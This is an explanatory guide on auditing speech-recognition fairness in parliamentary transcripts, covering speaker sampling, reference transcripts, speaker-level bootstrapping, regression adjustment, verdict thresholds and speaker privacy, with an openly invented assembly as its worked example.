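A parliament has a full list of its members, so auditors can measure recognition errors for every one. In the example, they take ten one-minute passages, or about 1,500 words, from each member. Equal samples prevent a minister who speaks every day from dominating the result. For the same reason, *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating each speaker's error rate first and then averaging over speakers.

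Auditors should pick the passages by their time in the recording, not from the text, because anyone who samples from the text will miss a member's intervention that the software left out. The passages should also include prepared speeches, replies and interruptions in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

Witnesses are too numerous to measure one by one, so auditors have to take a sample. The number of speakers needed in each group is roughly

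n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / gap)²

The gap is the smallest difference the auditors want to detect, and the spread is the standard deviation of individual speakers' error rates within a group. The two constants are set to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% significance level. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a spread of 15, Herron and colleagues get about 35 speakers per group. The number depends only on the ratio of spread to gap, so it is the same for a gap of 2 points and a spread of 3. Detecting a gap half as large with the same spread takes four times as many speakers. Recording more words from each speaker helps a little but can't replace recording more speakers.

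The invented assembly randomly selects 35 second-language witnesses and 35 others, and takes five minutes of speech from each. With the members' passages, that makes 22.5 hours of recordings. Transcription takes four to ten times the length of the recording, so one set of transcripts takes 90 to 225 hours of work.

### Making the reference transcripts

An audit tests both the AI draft and the published record, so it needs a separate transcript as the reference. People who know the speaker's dialect have to write that transcript from the audio, without seeing the draft.

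Professional transcribers disagree with one another. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Any two of them differed by 10% to 20%, which is more than many machine drafts differ from a reference. A recogniser's error rate could shift by 5% depending on which transcript served as the reference.

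Most of the differences between transcribers that could be classified were about whether to write down fillers, repetitions and false starts. The next most common were about grammar, where one transcriber kept a dialect form and another wrote the standard one. One company's style guide told its transcribers to follow English grammar conventions while "maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which doesn't help with a dialect that has its own conventions. A parliament's instructions should give examples of dialect forms, such as "needs repaired". Solberg and Ortiz's transcribers in Norway kept shared lists of dialect words so that they would all write each word the same way.

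Correcting the software's draft takes less work than transcribing from scratch, but it makes transcribers more likely to miss the software's errors. If they miss more in the worst drafts, the measured gap in error rates between groups will be too small. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons, used corrected drafts as references and checked them against transcripts made directly from the audio, but the check covered less than six minutes. A parliament that used corrected drafts as references would need a longer check, done separately for each group.

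*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of voice commands recorded by 593 Americans. Transcribers went over each recording repeatedly until three versions agreed, and linguists settled the 10% of recordings for which no three did. An expert then checked 200 recordings and found that 1.5% of the transcribed words were still wrong.

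That is good enough for scoring a draft with an error rate of 5%. But a published record may have fewer errors than the reference itself, and many of its apparent errors would be the transcriber's. Auditors should therefore listen again to every passage where the published record seems wrong.

If two transcribers still disagree about what a member said after listening together, the auditors can play the passage to the member. They can ask which words were spoken rather than what the member meant, since the member may prefer a better sentence than the one spoken. If that fails, they can accept either reading as correct or leave the passage out. They should report how many passages they left out for each group, in case most come from one group.

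### Scoring the draft and the published record

Auditors calculate the draft's word error rate and separately count omissions, words attributed to the wrong speaker, and errors that change the meaning, such as a lost "not". Two people should judge the meaning independently, without seeing the speaker's name, and at least one should know the speaker's dialect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports that measures based on meaning reveal biases that the word error rate hides. These measures can miss a lost negative, so they are better used to choose extra passages for people to read than to replace the readers.

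Word error rate doesn't work for the published record because it counts legitimate tidying as error. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) compared exact and tidied transcripts of the same recordings. The two versions shared all their content words but differed by 3.7% for prepared talks and 12.1% for meetings. Switching the reference from one version to the other raised Whisper's error rate on the talks from 5.7% to 7.3%, while the share of content words it missed stayed at 3.8%.

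That share is a useful first check on a published text. A person then has to sort the differences between the reference, the draft and the published text into permitted edits, errors the editors left in and errors they introduced. These are the invented assembly's results per 10,000 words.

| | Capital accent | Northern accent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 500 | 750 |
| Corrected by editors | 460 | 675 |
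| Left by editors | 40 | 75 |
| Introduced by editors | 10 | 15 |
| Errors in the published record | 50 | 90 |
| Of these, errors that change the meaning | 2 | 5 |

Editors corrected 92% of the errors for the capital's members and 90% for the northerners. This small difference widened the gap between the two groups, from 1.5 times as many errors for northern members in the drafts to 1.8 times as many in print. An audit of the published record alone couldn't have shown that most of the inequality began with the software.

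### Why the speaker is the unit, not the word

The drafts' average error rates are 5.0% for the capital's members, 7.5% for northerners and 7.0% for islanders. The sample contains 12,000 words from islanders. If every word were independent evidence, the gap between islanders and the capital's members would almost certainly be between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

But errors cluster by speaker. Software that gets one member's vowels wrong does so in speech after speech, so after the first few hundred words, more words from that member add little information. The 12,000 words come from only eight people, whose error rates are 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 15%. Two of them account for the whole gap, since the other six average 4.8%.

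A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on who happened to be in the group:

1. Draw eight islanders at random from the eight, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 of the capital's members in the same way.
3. Calculate the average error rate of each new group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
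5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest is the 95% confidence interval.

For the islanders, the interval runs from −0.5 to 5.0 points, so the dialect may have no effect on the software's accuracy or a very large one. For the 32 northerners, the gap is 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.7, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated comparisons between two recognisers whose errors were correlated within blocks, such as all the utterances of one speaker. A 95% interval should contain the true difference between the recognisers 95% of the time. With the strongest correlation, intervals calculated by resampling single utterances contained it only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for intervals calculated by resampling whole blocks.

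The mistake also leads to false findings of bias. In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups with the same true error rate. When each group had 100 speakers whose individual error rates varied a good deal, the usual method wrongly reported a significant gap in 43% of trials. The same method found significantly fewer errors for men than for women in one set of audiobook recordings, and significantly more in another set from the same collection. Neither gap was significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual speakers.

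Even a bootstrap of whole speakers is unreliable for very small groups. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) mentions a common rule that reliable intervals need 30 to 50 clusters (here, speakers), and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that a related method gets worse as clusters become fewer and less alike. The islanders' interval is already wide, but it is probably still too narrow.

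If a parliament has measured all its members, the right way to resample depends on the question. To find out whether these eight islanders got worse drafts last year, the auditors can resample passages within each member, since the only uncertainty is about which passages they drew. If the interval for the gap is, say, 1.2 to 2.8 points, these eight did get worse drafts on average. To find out whether the software handles the island dialect worse, and therefore what the next islander to win a seat can expect, the auditors need to resample speakers. They should say which question each interval is for.

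### Is it the accent or the microphone?

Northern members might sit further from their microphones, speak faster or use scripts less often. Liu, Veliche and Peng's method, a mixed-effects Poisson regression, estimates these influences together:

expected errors = words × exp(group + speaker + microphone + topic + speed + script)

The program estimates a number for each term. The speaker term lets each person's error rate differ from their group's, which prevents the false alarms described above. For the group term, exp(group) is the ratio between two groups' error rates when everything else in the formula is equal.

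In another simulation, speech recognition served two groups equally well, but a condition that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. A plain comparison reported a significant gap between the groups in 83% of trials, while the regression did so in only 5%.

In Veliche's recordings, Herron and colleagues found that men's error rates were about twice women's, and that people aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than both younger and older adults. The age difference makes little sense, because voices change little in middle age. Both differences disappeared when the researchers compared only people who matched on every other recorded characteristic, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. An unexplained gap between two middle-aged groups is therefore a useful sign that the groups differ in some other way.

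In the invented assembly, the northern members' ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3 after adjustment, with an interval of 1.1 to 1.6, so scripts and microphones explain only part of the gap. The assembly should publish both ratios, because the adjusted one suggests what to repair and the unadjusted one describes the record that northern members actually get, including errors caused by bad microphones. Some adjustments also remove part of what the auditors are looking for. If people with a certain accent tend to speak faster, adjusting for speed hides some of the accent's effect.

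### Reaching a verdict

Before the audit, the assembly set two limits. No group's drafts should have an error rate more than 1 point above its comparison group's, and no group's published speeches should have more than 1 extra meaning-changing error per 10,000 words.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes certifying a violation only if the whole interval lies above a limit fixed in advance. In its example, which uses American scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the method certified a violation against African Americans with a limit of 1 percentage point but not with a limit of 3 points. The choice of limit alone decided the result, so an assembly should have to defend its choice in public.

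A rule like this can miss violations when a group is small. With eight speakers, the interval is so wide that it will hardly ever lie entirely above the limit, and the assembly could report "no violation" for years. It is fairer to clear a group only if the whole interval lies below the limit, and to call the result undecided if the interval includes the limit.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
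|---|---|---|---|
| Northern and capital members, drafts | 2.5 points | 1.3 to 3.7 | Over the limit |
| Second-language and other witnesses, drafts | 6.0 points | 3.8 to 8.2 | Over the limit |
| Island and capital members, drafts | 2.0 points | −0.5 to 5.0 | Undecided |
| Northern and capital members, published errors that change the meaning | 3.0 per 10,000 words | 0.5 to 5.5 | Undecided |

The two undecided results need different remedies. The last row is based on only 42 errors, and a larger sample from the same members would narrow the interval. The interval already excludes zero, so there is probably a gap, but its size is still uncertain.

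The third row needs more speakers, and more minutes from the same eight islanders would hardly help. The assembly could combine its results with those of an island council that uses the same software, or pay islanders to record speeches. Plüss and colleagues had the same 3,515 sentences recorded in each of seven Swiss German dialects, so that topic and wording did not differ between dialects. Synthetic voices are cheaper, and *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) used 24 of them to read the same 120 texts. However, an artificial island accent may not sound like a real one.

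The two islanders with error rates of 12% and 15% shouldn't have to wait for any of this. Their drafts are poor whatever the cause, so somebody should test their microphones and listen to their recordings this week.

### Difference, ratio or worst-served speaker?

Suppose the assembly is considering a new recogniser and tests it on the same passages.

| | Capital accent | Northern accent | Difference | Ratio | Worst-served member |
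|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 points | 1.5 | 15% |
| New system | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 | 18% |

The difference in error rates shrinks while their ratio grows, which can happen whenever the rates fall. The worst-served member is also worse off than before. Calculation cannot settle which system is fairer, because each measure reflects a different idea of what members are owed.

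The difference in error rates best reflects the extra work and the extra risk of error. The ratio is a good warning that one group is being served worse, but *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face recognition, points out that it becomes unstable when the lower error rate is close to zero. This will often happen with serious errors in a published record. If one group has one such error and another has four, the ratio is 4, based on only five errors.

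The result also depends on which speakers the auditors use for comparison. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, improved a Dutch recogniser by training it on altered copies of its recordings. Its average error rate for five groups reading aloud, including children and non-native speakers, fell from 40.0% to 37.2%. The average gap between these groups and the best-recognised one grew from 23.2 to 23.6 points, but the average gap between them and adults reading the news shrank from 30.5 to 30.3 points. A parliament could instead compare each group with the average of all members, which avoids treating the capital's accent as the norm.

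Every audit should check the worst-served member individually, because a group average can hide one person's unusable drafts. Herron and colleagues suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates so that a few individuals don't distort a group's result. That is reasonable in a study of accents, but a parliamentary audit should keep these speakers because each represents a constituency. Some member will always rank last, partly by chance in which passages were sampled, so auditors should retest the five or so worst-served members on fresh passages before drawing conclusions.

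For the published record, it seems best to limit both the rate of meaning-changing errors for any single member and the difference between groups. The ratio can then serve as an early warning for the drafts.

### Labels, privacy and small groups

Auditors can measure the error rate for each member separately without labelling anyone, and this is the best place to start if the subject is sensitive. But to learn whether accent causes a high error rate, they need to know each member's accent.

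Asking speakers about their language background is better than guessing it. Plüss and colleagues' volunteers chose the dialect region that fitted them best and gave the postcode of the place where they grew up or went to school. The researchers then listened to a sample from each person to check. Veliche and colleagues also let people describe their own ethnicity and first language. On a form, speakers can explain that they moved at the age of ten, or that they speak differently at home and in the chamber, which an auditor can't learn from a constituency map.

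Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and cite a French law of 1978. Auditors can instead label the speech, by counting dialect features in the reference transcripts or measuring speaking speed, and check whether errors increase with either. This is often more informative than labelling speakers by ethnicity, since people who share an ethnic background may speak differently.

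Narrower groups describe speakers more precisely but contain fewer people. The drafts of older northern women's speech might be much worse than the results for any broader group suggest, but if there are only three such women, auditors can't draw conclusions about the group from them. Auditors can merge small groups, but a category such as "other accents" may combine people who speak very differently. A sensible compromise is to publish results for broad groups, review individual results privately and investigate any cluster of bad ones.

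Reporting results for small groups also puts privacy at risk. Anyone in the invented country could name its eight islanders, and a newspaper might turn a table of members' error rates into a ranking of who speaks worst. Each member should receive their own error rates, which should be published only if that member consents. Witnesses need more protection because they are not public figures. The committee's staff can offer them a voluntary form after the session, keep it separate from the evidence and destroy the link between the form and their names when the audit ends.

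### Why ask the speakers?

Error rates don't measure what people do to avoid errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) reports the experiences of 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When speech technology failed to recognise their speech, 83% repeated themselves and half stopped using it. 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words at the three sites where the questionnaire offered those options. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

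If a member of parliament stopped using dialect words to get a more accurate draft, the measured error rate would fall. Auditors would see an improvement, even though the member no longer felt free to speak normally. They would discover the change only by asking a question such as "Have you changed how you speak because of the transcripts?"

Many participants also blamed themselves, even when they knew the developers hadn't had people like them in mind. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". People who feel this way may be slow to complain, so a parliament shouldn't take a small number of correction requests from a group as evidence that its record is accurate. Members of the group could equally have given up checking.

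The study is limited evidence about official records. Its participants mostly used phones and voice assistants, where they saw each failure at once and had to handle it themselves. A member may never see the draft, which editors repair. Liang and Wassink also recruited only people from the communities they studied, so their results can't show how much more often these speakers have trouble than others do. A parliament should ask members and witnesses from every group the same questions: how often they check the record, what they have had to correct, which errors embarrassed them or misled others, and whether they have stopped asking for corrections.

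Speakers should have a say before the audit as well. A community advisory board in Seattle reviewed Liang and Wassink's questionnaire and suggested changes to its wording and content. Islanders could similarly help the invented assembly decide how to spell their words and which edits count as changing the meaning. They may well be willing, since three-quarters of the people in the study said they would contribute voice recordings to improve the technology. Some thought they should be paid, which seems reasonable.

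### What to publish, and when to act

An assembly should publish its plan before the audit and its results afterwards, including any inconclusive ones. Readers need the number of speakers in each group, the error rates for the draft and the published record, the gaps between groups with their uncertainty intervals, the rules for the reference transcripts, the number of passages left out and the exact version of the software. With this information, an outside researcher could repeat the audit on other debates.

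Audit results apply only to the version tested. A bootstrap doesn't capture the variation between training runs that *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* measured, so each update needs a new test. The assembly can keep the reference transcripts and run the new version on the same passages in an afternoon, as long as nobody has used that material for training. It should add new speakers after every election.

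Results should have consequences that the assembly has agreed in advance. These would suit the invented one:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A group's drafts are over the limit | Give editors more time for these speeches at once, and test other software or local training within six months |
| A group's published record is over the limit | Have a second editor who knows the accent check these speeches against the sound |
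| A result is undecided | Collect the missing evidence by a fixed date, with extra checks until then |
| A member's drafts are regularly very poor | Check the microphone, and type the speeches from the recording if that is quicker |
| An update makes any group's drafts clearly worse | Keep the old version until the supplier has explained the change |

One named official should be responsible for the audit. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that when several parties build and run parts of a system, there may be no one accountable for the harm it causes. In a parliament, the software company can blame the microphones, the technicians can blame the software, and the editors can blame the deadline.

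The auditors will also have found sentences in the published record that misreport what a speaker said. The assembly should correct these straight away, even if the speaker's deadline for requesting a correction has passed, and tell the speaker it has done so.
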